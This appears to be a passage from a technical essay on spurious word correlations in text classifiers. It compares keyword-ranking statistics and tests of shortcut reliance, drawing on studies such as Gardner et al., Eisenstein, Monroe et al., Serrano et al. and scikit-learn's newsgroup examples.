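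They used six datasets with two categories each. IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and SST contain film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. The Twitter set separates positive from negative emotions, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The categories were equally large, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers deleted everything but the stop words from each text and shuffled what remained. They then trained BERT, a neural language model that had already learned from a large amount of general text, on these remnants. They also used a simple count-based score:

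score = Σ log (P(w) / Q(w))

The sum runs over every stop word in the text. P(w) is the word's share of all stop words in the positive training texts, and Q(w) is the same share in the negative ones. The classifier labels a text positive if its score is above zero. This is naive Bayes with equal priors and a vocabulary of stop words.

| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, shuffled stop words | Count-based score, stop words |
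|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.2% | 68.7% | 64.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.2% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| Twitter | 98.4% | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| SST | 92.4% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Yelp | 97.6% | 77.3% | 70.4% |
| BoolQ | 66.9% | 63.1% | 57.5% |

Classifiers using only stop words did better than guessing on every dataset, and on three of them simply counting those words worked about as well as BERT or slightly better. Liusie and colleagues go too far in treating all of this accuracy as spurious, because their stop-word list, taken from the language-processing library NLTK, includes "not", "no" and "very". "Not" can reverse an opinion, so negative reviews may well use it more often because of its meaning. The experiment doesn't separate such words from "the" and "of".

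Liusie and colleagues also tested whether models trained on complete IMDB reviews had learned from the stop words. Given only the shuffled stop words of new IMDB reviews, BERT was right 57.7% of the time, and a network of the same design without pretraining was right 60.0% of the time. On stop words from Twitter, both fell to about 50%, so what they had learned about these words did not help there. On full Twitter texts, the predictions of the network without pretraining still followed the IMDB pattern of stop words, while BERT's did so only mildly.

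### Why very frequent words are the most exposed

A small bias in collection is enough to tie a common word to a category. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a simple model to show how. Suppose that a word would be equally common in two categories if nobody interfered. Someone collecting examples finds the word odd in category B, and whenever it turns up there, they discard the text with probability r and draw another. For every text with the word that they keep in category A, they keep 1 − r in category B. The share of texts with the word that belong to category A is therefore

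P(A | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

If the person discards one in ten, the share is 52.6%. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the results of many biases look similar, not that people really work this way.

In a small sample, a share of 52.6% is indistinguishable from an even split. The standard error, which measures how far a share typically strays by chance, is √(0.25 / n) for a word that occurs in n texts and has no real tie. It is 5 percentage points with 100 texts, about twice the 2.6-point skew, and falls to half a point with 10,000 texts, less than a fifth of the skew. Collecting more data in the same way makes the skew easier to detect but doesn't shrink it. Very common words therefore often get a high z-statistic, the number of standard errors between a share and the expected one, which is why Serrano and colleagues left stop words out of their list of suspect words.

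A word's skew toward one class can be certain but tiny, and a classifier adds up many such skews. In naive Bayes, a word with a split of 52.6% to 47.4% shifts the log-odds by about 0.104 per occurrence, which would rarely decide the label alone. Twenty such words that lean the same way add up to about 2.1, which gives odds of roughly eight to one. Words in a real text lean in both directions and partly cancel out, yet the count-based score of Liusie and colleagues reached 70.4% on Yelp by adding up only this kind of evidence.

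Common words are also useful more often. In SNLI, "nobody" almost determines the category, but it occurs in fewer than one in 200 training examples. When training penalises large weights, as it usually does in logistic regression, a large weight on such a rare word brings little benefit because it helps with so few texts. A small weight on a word found in most texts adds almost nothing to the penalty and slightly improves many predictions.

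### Should any single word count as evidence?

The calculation above assumed that the word would be equally common in both categories without the bias. Gardner and colleagues believe this is the right assumption for every word, at least in tasks that require an understanding of language. They call such a task a competency problem and define it by the condition

P(y | x) = 1 / (number of categories)

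for every category y and every single feature x. In other words, knowing that one particular word is present should never make any category more likely. If it does, the correlation is spurious.

Their main example is "amazing" in film reviews. It occurs more often in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a denial, a metaphor or a sarcastic remark, and would not judge a review by that word alone. They think the correlation reflects how people happen to write reviews and is little evidence of whether a machine can combine words into a meaning. They concede that a program built only to sort film reviews accurately should use the correlation. Their rule applies to tests of understanding, which a program shouldn't be able to pass by looking up single words.

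There seems to be no good reason to apply the rule only to single words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives the example of a training set with four phrases, where "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once in each category, so the set satisfies the rule. A classifier could still memorise the four pairs, and it would then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". The pairs could be balanced too, and then longer combinations, but if every combination were balanced, a classifier would have nothing left to learn from the dataset.

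### Eisenstein's reply

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that the rule treats very different correlations alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might be correlated with praise, "pizza" because these reviewers like it. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but few are likely to use "amazing" as a complaint. Changing "pizza" to "movie" also doesn't change the opinion, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

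Eisenstein makes the argument precise with a toy grammar. Every sentence names a food, continues with a verb such as "was" or "wasn't", and ends with an adjective. The food has no effect on the sentiment, which depends only on the verb and the adjective. The grammar produces the combinations with these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α) / 4 | (1 − α) / 4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α) / 4 | (1 + α) / 4 |

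The number α measures how strongly the reviewers prefer pizza. Half of all sentences are about pizza, so the probability that a pizza sentence is positive is (1 + α) / 2. If α is 0.5, this probability is 75%, and the word "pizza" predicts positive sentiment. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment of any sentence. Eisenstein calls this counterfactual invariance, meaning that no change to the feature would change the correct category. A word can therefore be informative about the correct category without affecting it.

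A word can also affect a sentence's meaning without being tied to a category. Suppose writers negate the verb in one sentence out of ten, whether they are praising or complaining, so that some of the praise reads "wasn't disappointing". The verb alone then doesn't predict the sentiment, but an adjective such as "delicious" indicates praise 90% of the time. If writers instead negated half of their sentences, "delicious" would be equally common in praise and complaints. Neither the verb nor the adjective alone would then predict the sentiment, although changing either would still reverse it.

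The grammar satisfies Gardner and colleagues' rule completely only when reviewers have no favourite food and negate exactly half of their sentences of each kind. A larger grammar would need many more such coincidences. Eisenstein concludes that correlations between single words and categories are normal in language and are not in themselves evidence of biased annotators. A correlation is worrying when the word is informative but changing it would not change the correct category, as with "pizza", because tastes differ between groups of writers far more than word meanings do.

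This seems the better account of which correlations will fail on new data, but it is harder to apply. We can calculate P(y | x) from a labelled dataset alone, but we need knowledge of the task to tell how changing a word would affect the correct category. Eisenstein argues that no useful definition of "spurious" can do without that knowledge.

### Trying both views on "amazing" and "invoice"

The two views disagree about whether the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews is spurious, but they suit different purposes. Under the competency rule, the correlation is spurious, and a dataset meant to test understanding should contain enough sarcastic and negated uses of the word to cancel it. Eisenstein's view treats the correlation as legitimate because the word affects the opinion. A company that wants to sort reviews should keep the correlation and accept some errors on sarcasm.

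The competency rule makes little sense for "invoice" in the help-desk data, where about 91% of the word's occurrences are in billing messages. To satisfy the rule, the company would have to collect as many outage and account messages about invoices as billing messages. Doing so would hide one of the clearest signs of what customers want. Gardner and colleagues limit their claim to complex language understanding, and sorting messages by subject often requires much less.

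Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, divide the test of changing the word into two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text would leave its category if another suitable word replaced this one. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text outside the category would move that text into the category. In film reviews, "Titanic" scores close to zero on both, so it is irrelevant. "Not" has a high probability of necessity, since removing it often changes the category, but a low probability of sufficiency, since its effect depends on the words around it. Joshi and colleagues argue that a good classifier must use such words but never rely on them alone.

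"Invoice" could score low on both numbers. A customer who writes "the invoice is wrong, you charged my card twice" would still be reporting a billing problem without the word "invoice". Someone who writes "the website is down and I can't download my invoice" is reporting an outage, even though the word is there. The two numbers would therefore wrongly put "invoice" in the same group as "ticket". Messages about a subject usually contain several words that point to it, so no single one is necessary.

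### A criterion for topic, sentiment and inference

To test whether a word is legitimate evidence for a category, a person can take some ordinary texts that contain it and blank out the other words that point to the same category. If changing the word could then change the correct category, the word is legitimate evidence. If no reasonable substitute would make a difference, the tie is spurious, however strong it is in the data. The person judging must know what the categories mean and must not look at the word's statistics.

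When the categories are topics, replacing "invoice" with "password" in "I have a question about my invoice" moves the message from billing to account, so "invoice" passes the test. "Ticket" in the footer fails because the company could replace it with "case" or "reference" without changing any message's category. "Regards" at the end of an email fails for the same reason. The judgement depends on how people use the word in a particular collection, so "ticket" would pass at a theatre's help desk if customers wrote about the tickets they had bought.

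"Amazing" is relevant to sentiment, while "pizza" and "Titanic" are not. "Not" is also relevant, but a bag-of-words classifier can only give it one fixed weight, which will be wrong in phrases such as "not bad". The error there lies in how the classifier uses the word. Most other function words are irrelevant to sentiment. Identity terms are usually irrelevant to toxicity, since replacing one group's name with another's rarely makes a polite comment rude.

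Inference needs a stricter version because the category describes a relation between two sentences. "Nobody is outside" contradicts a caption about children playing in a park, but it follows from one that says the street is completely empty. Changing "nobody" can change the correct answer, so a classifier has to consider the word together with the caption. Any information that "nobody" gives on its own is spurious, so the competency rule is sensible here. Serrano and colleagues apply it only to inference and to deciding whether two questions are duplicates, where they consider it relatively uncontroversial.

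## How shortcuts show up in keyword rankings

That test requires choosing which words to examine, because there are usually too many to try them all. In scikit-learn's *Real world datasets*, about 2,000 posts from four of the 20 Newsgroups contain 34,118 different words. A keyword ranking narrows the search by ordering words by how strongly a statistic or the trained classifier associates them with a category.

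Different ranking formulas produce very different keyword lists from the same texts. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared about ten of them on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000, to find words that distinguish Democrats from Republicans. The goal was to describe how the parties talk, not to build a classifier, but the subject is familiar enough that a reader can tell when a list makes no sense.

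### Frequency and TF-IDF

The simplest ranking orders words by N(w, c), the number of times the word w occurs in category c. It favours words that are common everywhere. Comparing these counts between categories also favours the category with more text. For example, Republicans said more about abortion over one two-year period, so subtracting one party's counts from the other's made "the", "of" and "and" look like Republican words.

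Dividing a word's count by the total number of words in the category, N(w, c) / N(c), corrects for the amount of text but not for how common the word is. After this correction, "to" dominated the Democratic list and "the" dominated the Republican one. The share of a very common word varies by chance much more in absolute terms than the share of a rare one, so ranking words by differences in share picks out common words. Many people delete stop words to fix this, but Monroe and colleagues object that doing so would remove "her", which almost certainly matters in a debate about abortion, and would promote "Senate", which is merely frequent.

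Bursts of a repeated word also distort raw counts. In OpenWebText, a collection of 8.7 billion words from web pages, Sharoff found that the programming term "stdclass" ranked about 2,180th by frequency, between "combined" and "percentage".

Mean TF-IDF averages a word's TF-IDF score over the documents of a category:

mean TF-IDF(w, c) = (1 / D(c)) × Σ f(w, d) × ln(D / D(w))

The sum runs over the documents d in category c, and D(c) is the number of those documents. The logarithm is the same for every document, so the score is the word's average count in the category times its inverse document frequency. Words score high if they are frequent in the category and absent from most of the collection. The formula doesn't compare categories, so the same word can top the lists for several categories.

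Class-based TF-IDF joins all the documents of a category into one long document first. A common version is

score(w, c) = (N(w, c) / N(c)) × ln(1 + A / N(w))

where A is the average number of words per category and N(w) is the word's total count in the collection. It favours words that are frequent in the category and fairly rare overall. It ignores how many documents contain the word, so a word printed once in every document and a word repeated in a few can get the same discount.

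The ordinary TF-IDF factor, ln(D / D(w)), works badly on joined documents. Monroe and colleagues had only two joined documents, one for each party, so the factor was zero for every word that both parties used. The top words in each party's list were ones the other party never used, such as "bankruptcy" for the Democrats and "infant" for the Republicans.

### PMI, LMI and chi-squared

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word's occurrences fall in a category with how often one would expect them to:

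PMI(w, c) = ln(P(c | w) / P(c))

Here P(c | w) is the share of the word's occurrences that are in category c, and P(c) is the category's share of all the text. As Gardner and colleagues point out, P(c) is the same for every word, so PMI orders a category's words by P(c | w) alone. A word that occurs only once in the collection has P(c | w) = 1 for the category it appears in, so it ties for first place there.

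Researchers usually deal with this by setting a minimum count, but the choice of minimum is arbitrary, and the list then tends to fill with words just above it. Monroe and colleagues describe the same problem in a list of baby names that best indicate educated parents, which was limited to names that appeared at least ten times. They suspect that the top names, such as Lucienne and Dov, appeared ten times or not much more. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *A Feature Selection Approach Based on Interclass and Intraclass Relative Contributions*, report that mutual information did worst in earlier comparisons of methods for choosing a classifier's vocabulary, and attribute this to its bias toward rare words.

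Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by how often the word and the category occur together:

LMI(w, c) = P(w, c) × PMI(w, c)

where P(w, c) is N(w, c) divided by the number of words in the collection. This favours common words, even when they are only moderately skewed towards the category.

The chi-squared statistic starts from a table of four counts, with the word and all other words in the rows and the category and all other categories in the columns. It measures how far the counts are from those one would expect if the word had no tie to the category:

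χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The score rises with the evidence for a difference, so both frequency and skew increase it. It doesn't show the direction of the difference, so a word that is unusually rare in billing messages can score as high as one that is unusually common there. The table can also count the documents that contain a word instead of every occurrence, which can greatly change the score of a word that is repeated within documents.

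### Log-odds and z-statistics

If a word makes up y of the n words in a category, its odds there are y / (n − y). The log-odds ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between the word's odds in one category and its odds in another. Like PMI, it favours rare words. For example, the odds of saying "baby" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, which makes sense, but the odds of saying "April" were 7.4 times as high.

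Monroe and colleagues therefore divide the log-odds ratio by its standard error, and add imaginary occurrences to the counts before they start:

δ(w) = ln((y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)) − ln((y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α))

z(w) = δ(w) / √(1 / (y₁ + α) + 1 / (y₂ + α))

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two categories. The number of imaginary occurrences of the word is α, and α₀ is the total for all words. Together these numbers form a Dirichlet prior, which describes what one expects before seeing the data. Monroe and colleagues set each α in proportion to the word's frequency in Senate speeches on all topics. "The" then gets many imaginary occurrences in both parties' speeches, so it ranks high only if its use differs greatly between the parties.

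Dividing by the standard error alone gave sensible lists, but a few function words remained. Adding the prior replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the top 20 Republican words with "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary".

The z-statistic of Gardner and colleagues compares a word's share in a category with the share expected if the word carried no information:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

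Here p̂ is the observed P(c | w), p₀ is 1 divided by the number of categories, and n is the number of times the word occurs. On SNLI, which has three categories, they corrected for testing 28,000 words at once, which puts the significance threshold at a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times therefore counts as suspicious only if at least 57% of its occurrences are in one category, while 36% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times. As a result, the statistic gives high values to frequent words with small but statistically reliable skews. "For" and "to" had the highest values for neutral sentences, which might be partly because annotators liked to add clauses of purpose.

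Gardner and colleagues count every appearance of a word in a text separately. Their formula treats these appearances as independent observations, but they are not, because a word that appears once in a document is more likely to appear there again (burstiness). Ten uses of a word in one document raise n as much as one use in each of ten documents, even though they are weaker evidence of a general pattern. The standard error of Monroe and colleagues also depends only on total counts, so both statistics can overstate the evidence for a repeated word.

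### Ranking "invoice" and "ticket"

The help-desk corpus has 50,000 words in each category. "Ticket" occurs 4,000 times in billing messages and 4,000 times elsewhere, while "invoice" occurs 1,000 times in billing messages and 100 times elsewhere. The table gives each word's scores for billing, assuming no message contains "invoice" more than once. The log-odds compare billing with the other two categories combined, and the scikit-learn scores are taken before any length normalisation.

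| Ranking for billing | "invoice" | "ticket" | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | 1,000 | 4,000 | ticket |
| Mean TF-IDF, standard formula | 1.00 | 0 | invoice |
| Mean TF-IDF, scikit-learn's formula | 2.00 | 4.00 | ticket |
| Class-based TF-IDF | 0.077 | 0.158 | ticket |
| PMI | 1.00 | 0.41 | invoice |
| LMI | 0.0067 | 0.0108 | ticket |
| Chi-squared, counting words | 1,653 | 1,056 | invoice |
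| Chi-squared, counting messages | 2,591 | 0 | invoice |
| z-score of the log-odds, no prior | 28.7 | 32.9 | ticket |
| z-statistic of Gardner and colleagues | 40.5 | 31.6 | invoice |

PMI ranks "invoice" higher because 91% of its occurrences are in billing messages, compared with 50% for "ticket". LMI reverses the order because "ticket" is four times as common in those messages.

Monroe and colleagues say that ranking by chi-squared gives nearly the same result as ranking by the z-score of the log-odds. That holds for "ticket", where the square root of chi-squared (1,056) is 32.5, close to the z-score. It doesn't hold for "invoice". The standard error of the log-odds for "invoice" depends mostly on the word's 100 occurrences outside billing, and with so few, the size of the ratio is uncertain. Chi-squared measures only how surprising the counts would be if the word and the category were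 unrelated, and for "invoice" they would be extremely surprising.

The ranking also depends on the prior. If the prior comes from the help desk's own messages and is given the weight of 10,000 words, the two z-scores are almost equal, at 29.9 for "invoice" and 30.6 for "ticket". If it is given the weight of 50,000 words, "invoice" ranks higher, at 27.8 to 24.8. Someone who ran only one of these rankings could easily misjudge how prominent the footer is.

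Rankings are much clearer when they count the messages that contain a word instead of the word's occurrences. Every message contains "ticket", so exactly a third of the messages with the word are billing messages, as expected for a word unrelated to any category. The PMI, chi-squared value and Gardner and colleagues' z-statistic for "ticket" all fall to zero, while "invoice" keeps its high scores.

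The standard TF-IDF formula also gives "ticket" a score of zero, but only because its second factor counts the documents that contain the word. Ahmed and colleagues define a similar score, TF-ICF, in which that factor is the logarithm of the total number of words divided by the word's total count. In a billing message that uses "ticket" four times and "invoice" once, "ticket" scores 4 × ln(150,000 / 8,000), or 11.7, and "invoice" scores 4.9.

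Scikit-learn adds 1 to the logarithm, which has a similar effect. According to *sklearn.feature extraction.text.TfidfTransformer*, this is meant to keep words that occur in all documents from being "entirely ignored".

### What disagreement between rankings reveals

A useful check is to calculate the same statistic twice, first counting every occurrence of a word and then counting each document only once. If a word ranks high on the first list and disappears from the second, its association with the category comes from repetition within documents. A disagreement between PMI and LMI is weaker evidence of repetition, because almost any common word with a slight skew ranks higher under LMI.

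Sharoff made a similar comparison on web text, capping how much each text could add to a word's count and then ranking words by the difference between the raw and capped counts. In ukWac, a collection of British web pages, the list included "insurance", "search" and "nigritude". "Nigritude" came from a 2004 contest to reach the top of Google's results for the nonsense phrase "nigritude ultramarine", and many of the contestants' pages were still online when the collectors gathered the data. The ranking identifies words that come in bursts, but those words aren't necessarily irrelevant, since "insurance" could be a good keyword for pages about insurance.

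The double count can't separate relevant repetition from irrelevant repetition either. The numbers in the Reuters earnings stories are relevant, but they would look just like "ticket". The double count also misses a word that only one form prints, because it would be at the top of both lists.

Boilerplate sometimes gives itself away by its regularity. Zhou and colleagues describe a ranking based on the t-test, which compares a word's average count in a category with its average count in the whole collection:

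t(w, c) = (mean count in c − mean count overall) / (s × √(1 / D(c) − 1 / D))

where s measures how much the counts vary within the categories. For "ticket", s is zero, because every billing message has exactly four occurrences and every other message exactly two, so the score is infinite. Real footers would vary a little more, for example when customers quote earlier messages. But a count that hardly changes from one message to the next suggests that a machine printed the word, since the words that people choose tend to come in bursts.

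Zhou and colleagues also propose a measure that combines occurrences with documents. For each category, it multiplies the word's share of the category's text by the category's share of the documents that contain the word. To get a word's score for billing, subtract outage's product from billing's, subtract account's product from billing's, and add the two differences. "Invoice" scores 0.036 for billing and "ticket" scores 0.027. Counting documents moves "ticket" below "invoice" but doesn't remove it, so a developer who used this measure to choose a vocabulary would probably keep the footer's words.

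### The model's own weights on 20 Newsgroups

All these statistics describe the data. Ranking words by their learned weights describes the classifier instead, but the ranking can be just as misleading if it doesn't compare categories. A scikit-learn example trained a naive Bayes classifier on TF-IDF scores from four newsgroups (atheism, computer graphics, space and religion) and printed the ten words with the highest weights for each. "The" came first on all four lists, which also all included "of", "to", "and", "in", "is" and "it". The only words about a topic were "graphics" and "space".

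A naive Bayes weight is the logarithm of a word's share of the category's text, so ranking words by weight ranks them by frequency. A word that is equally common in all four groups adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on the decision. The four lists therefore don't show that the classifier uses "the" to tell the groups apart. In the help desk example, too, "ticket" has a higher weight than "invoice" for billing and than "down" for outage.

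Subtracting the weights for another category solves this. Each "invoice" then adds 3.00 for billing over outage, and each "ticket" adds 0.69. But "ticket" appears four times as often as "invoice" in a billing message, so "invoice" contributes 3.00 in total and "ticket" contributes 2.77, almost the same. Ranking words by weight alone would make the footer look much less important than it is.

The accompanying notes on the newsgroups describe other problems, which are easier to see in an older version of the lists in scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*. The older lists have no function words, but "edu" and "com", from email addresses, appear under all four groups. "Lines", "subject" and "organization" are names of header fields, and "livesey" and "keith" are names of people who posted at the time. "Article" and "writes" come from the line that introduces a quotation from an earlier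 post.

scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* used a better ranking on the same four groups. It trained a ridge classifier, another linear model, after deleting stop words and any word found in more than half of the posts. It then multiplied each weight by the word's average TF-IDF score, so that a word had to be both influential and reasonably common to rank high. The developers repeated this after stripping headers, signatures and quotations.

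| Newsgroup | Top five words, full posts | Top five words, stripped posts |
|---|---|---|
| Atheism | keith, god, atheists, people, caltech | don, people, say, religion, post |
| Graphics | graphics, university, thanks, does, image | graphics, file, thanks, image, does |
| Space | space, nasa, orbit, moon, access | space, like, nasa, orbit, launch |
| Religion | christian, com, god, morality, people | god, christian, jesus, christians, wrong |

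To find out where "caltech" came from, the developers printed a post that contained it. The post was a reply to Keith Allan Schneider, whose address ended in caltech.edu, and the software that quoted his message had also inserted his name and address. One active member's name and address could thus appear in many other people's posts, and a classifier could recognise the atheism group by who took part.

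Stripping removed the names and addresses but left other questionable words. "Thanks" remained a top word for graphics, perhaps because people went there to ask for help, though the word has nothing to do with graphics. "Don" is probably a fragment of "don't" that the software produced when it split the word.

With the full posts, naive Bayes had an average F1 of 0.882 over the four groups. Using scikit-learn to strip only the test posts lowered the score to 0.773. Stripping the training posts as well gave 0.770, so retraining on cleaner text did not restore the original score.

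Not all of the lost 11 points came from shortcuts. The removed headers include the subject line, and a subject such as "Re: Morality?" is legitimate evidence of the topic. The removed quotations contain arguments about the topic as well as names. Measuring how much names and subject lines each contributed would require removing them one at a time.

### Warning signs in a keyword list

When the same words rank at the top for several categories, the ranking formula is the first thing to check. If it doesn't compare categories, as with the naive Bayes lists, common words will appear in every list, however the classifier uses them. Class-based TF-IDF ranks "ticket" above "invoice" for billing and narrowly above "down" for outage. Related categories naturally share some words, such as "god" for atheism and religion, but it is harder to justify "edu" appearing under graphics, space and religion.

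Function words are suspect when they rank high in a comparison between categories, as "for" and "to" did for neutral sentences in SNLI. They often reflect the style of the people who wrote the examples. But one shouldn't delete them automatically, because some carry meaning, like "her" in the abortion debate and "not" in reviews.

Boilerplate includes header fields, words from menus and forms, and phrases that software adds to quotations. Names of people, companies and universities, parts of email addresses, and dates are similar signs of a shortcut, because they tend to identify where or when a text was written instead of what it is about. "April" in the Senate speeches may be an example. A classifier that relies on such words may do well until it is used on texts involving different people.

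An odd word can also be relevant. "Bankruptcy" looks out of place among the top Democratic words on abortion, but Monroe and colleagues trace it to an amendment by Senator Charles Schumer, meant to stop abortion clinic protesters from using bankruptcy to avoid fines. They still doubt that it is one of the most important words in the debate. The quickest way to check a suspicious word is usually to read a few of the texts that contain it, as in scikit-learn's "caltech" example.

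### What keyword lists can miss

A list that compares one category with all the others can hide a contrast between two categories. Suppose another word occurs 1,000 times in billing messages, 500 times in outage messages and never in account messages. A third of its occurrences are in the outage category, so its PMI there is zero. It doesn't appear on the outage list, even though it is strong evidence for outage over account. Finding such words requires a separate ranking for each pair of categories, or three rankings for the help desk and 190 for the full set of 20 Newsgroups.

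Learned weights are hard to interpret when words occur together. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* explains that a weight describes the relationship between a feature and the target when all other features stay the same. PMI, by contrast, is computed for each word separately. If the help desk's footer repeated "ticket", "reference" and "desk" in the same proportions, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights could give each word about a third of the weight that "ticket" would have alone. All three might then rank below "invoice", although the footer as a whole would matter as much as before. When words almost always occur together, small changes in the training data can also shift weight from one to another, so a word may drop in the ranking even though the classifier still depends on the footer just as much.

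A keyword ranking always has top words, even when the categories don't differ. Monroe and colleagues tested this on senators' speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no difference between the parties. They used a prior that sets small differences to exactly zero, and only a handful of words kept a nonzero score. An ordinary ranking of the same speeches would have produced a full list of words that looked partisan. Shuffling the category labels and ranking the words again is a similar check, because it shows how high words can score by chance.

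A high rank doesn't prove that a classifier relies on a word. A statistic such as PMI is calculated from the labeled data, so its ranking doesn't depend on the classifier. A low rank doesn't rule out reliance either, and PMI in particular can miss identity terms that affect a toxicity classifier. Even a learned weight measures only the effect of one more occurrence of a word, not how many predictions would change without it.

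Gardner and colleagues checked how well their z-statistic matched the behaviour of neural models. For each category, they took the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word to a model by itself. On SNLI, the high-ranking words raised the average probability of their category by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction, compared with the low-ranking words. On RTE, an inference dataset with about a hundredth as much training data, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points, but the model was also different. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the models may treat the same words differently in complete sentences.

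## Testing whether the classifier uses the word

Testing a classifier on complete texts is fairer than testing it on single words. If the classifier relies on a suspect word, it should do well on texts where the word suggests the correct category and badly on texts where it suggests the wrong one. An ordinary labelled test set often contains both kinds of text, so the comparison doesn't require editing any.

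### Accuracy where word and category disagree

In the help-desk collection that combined emails with web messages, every email contained "regards" and 80% of the emails were about outages. A classifier that learned to treat "regards" as a sign of an outage would be accurate on emails about outages and make many mistakes on emails about billing. Its accuracy across all emails could still look good, because "outage" is the right answer for four out of five of them.

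Serrano and colleagues turn this comparison into a significance test. They take a word and find the category it is most strongly associated with in the training data. They then divide the test examples containing the word into a usual-label set, for examples in that category, and an unusual-label set, for examples in any other category. The null hypothesis is that the classifier is equally accurate on both sets, and the alternative is that it is more accurate on the usual-label set.

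They then use a permutation test to calculate how often chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as the real one. The test shuffles which examples the classifier got wrong, while keeping the size of each set and the total number of mistakes fixed. Suppose the test set has 20 emails, 16 about outages and 4 about billing, and the classifier gets three wrong, all about billing. Three mistakes can fall on 20 emails in 1,140 ways, and only 4 of those put all three on billing emails. The p-value is therefore 4 / 1,140, or about 0.35%.

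In general, let n be the number of test examples that contain the word, u the number in the usual-label set, r the number that the classifier gets right, and k the number it gets right in the usual-label set. Then

p = Σ C(u, i) × C(n − u, r − i) / C(n, r)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and i runs from k up to the largest possible value. No actual shuffling is necessary, and the p-value is exact.

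Testing 150 words separately would produce some significant results by chance. Serrano and colleagues avoid this by pooling the words into one test. For each category, they take the 50 words with the highest z-statistics, leaving out stop words. On SNLI, these include "outdoors" and "animal" for entailment, "sleeping" and "cat" for contradiction, and "friends" and "tall" for neutral. They merge all the usual-label sets into one and all the unusual-label sets into another. An example can be in both sets. A contradiction about a cat outdoors has the usual label for "cat" and an unusual label for "outdoors".

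They applied the test to RoBERTa-large, a pretrained neural model similar to BERT, which they fine-tuned three times on each of three datasets. They also trained a smaller neural network, an LSTM, on each dataset from scratch. QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, and QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question. Serrano and colleagues report these p-values:

| Dataset | RoBERTa, three training runs | LSTM trained from scratch |
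|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.9 × 10^-35, 1.1 × 10^-23, 2.2 × 10^-23 | 5.9 × 10^-83 |
| QQP | 2.4 × 10^-26, 2.6 × 10^-20, 2.3 × 10^-17 | about 10^-638 |
| QNLI | 0.0057, 0.024, 0.053 | 3.1 × 10^-61 |

The results on SNLI and QQP are almost certainly not due to chance. RoBERTa's results on QNLI are mixed, with one run not significant at the usual 5% level. Words in QNLI are less skewed on average than words in the other two datasets, but the LSTM's very small p-value shows that a model can still pick up the skew.

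Even a small gap in accuracy can produce a tiny p-value if the test set is large enough, so the p-value doesn't measure how strongly the classifier relies on a word. Anyone who uses the test should report the two accuracies alongside the p-value. The pooled version also doesn't show which words are responsible for the gap.

The unusual examples may also be harder. Serrano and colleagues discuss "favorite", one of the top words for neutral sentences in SNLI. Photo captions rarely show what anyone likes, so a sentence about someone's favourite thing is normally neutral. The exceptions may be poor examples that any classifier would struggle with. The calculation also assumes that the classifier guesses each category about equally often. A help-desk classifier that guessed "outage" too often on every kind of message would make most of its mistakes on billing emails even if it ignored "regards".

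The test doesn't work for the original footer. No message has the wrong footer for its category, so the unusual-label set is empty. The company needs messages from another source.

### Data from another source

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular fake-news collection of 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Classifiers trained on the collection routinely score above 98%. Such high scores are suspicious because deciding whether a claim is true usually takes evidence from outside the text.

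Verma removed the agency's name and duplicate articles, then trained linear classifiers on TF-IDF scores. The best had an F1 of 0.991 on a random test set. Verma then trained the same kind of classifier on some subject sections, mostly about politics, and tested it on others, such as world news. F1 fell to 0.807.

Most of that drop came from the lower proportion of fake articles, not from shortcuts. Only 12% of the articles in the new test set were fake, compared with 46% in the random one. When fake articles are rare, even a few false alarms among the many real ones can outnumber the correct detections. F1 was 0.943 after resampling restored the original proportions. Average precision, which measures how well the classifier's scores rank fake articles above real ones and needs no cut-off, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Only about five points of the eighteen-point drop therefore reflect a real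 loss of ability.

A bigger change of source lowered accuracy far more. Verma trained the same linear classifier on the whole collection and tested it on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. It was right 52.0% of the time, while always answering "real" would have been right 56.4% of the time. Verma calls this test decisive, which seems too strong. The statements average 18 words and the articles 415, so the classifier might have failed on such short texts whatever it had learned. Verma acknowledges this and suggests repeating the test with full articles.

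Some tests that seem stricter did not reveal the shortcut. Training on older articles and testing on newer ones barely lowered average precision, to 0.9964, presumably because the publishers' house styles hadn't changed. When Verma held back validation articles from the training topics, F1 on them was 0.993, about the same as with a random split. A new source has to differ in whatever carries the shortcut. For the help desk, that means testing on messages from a different form rather than next month's messages from the old one.

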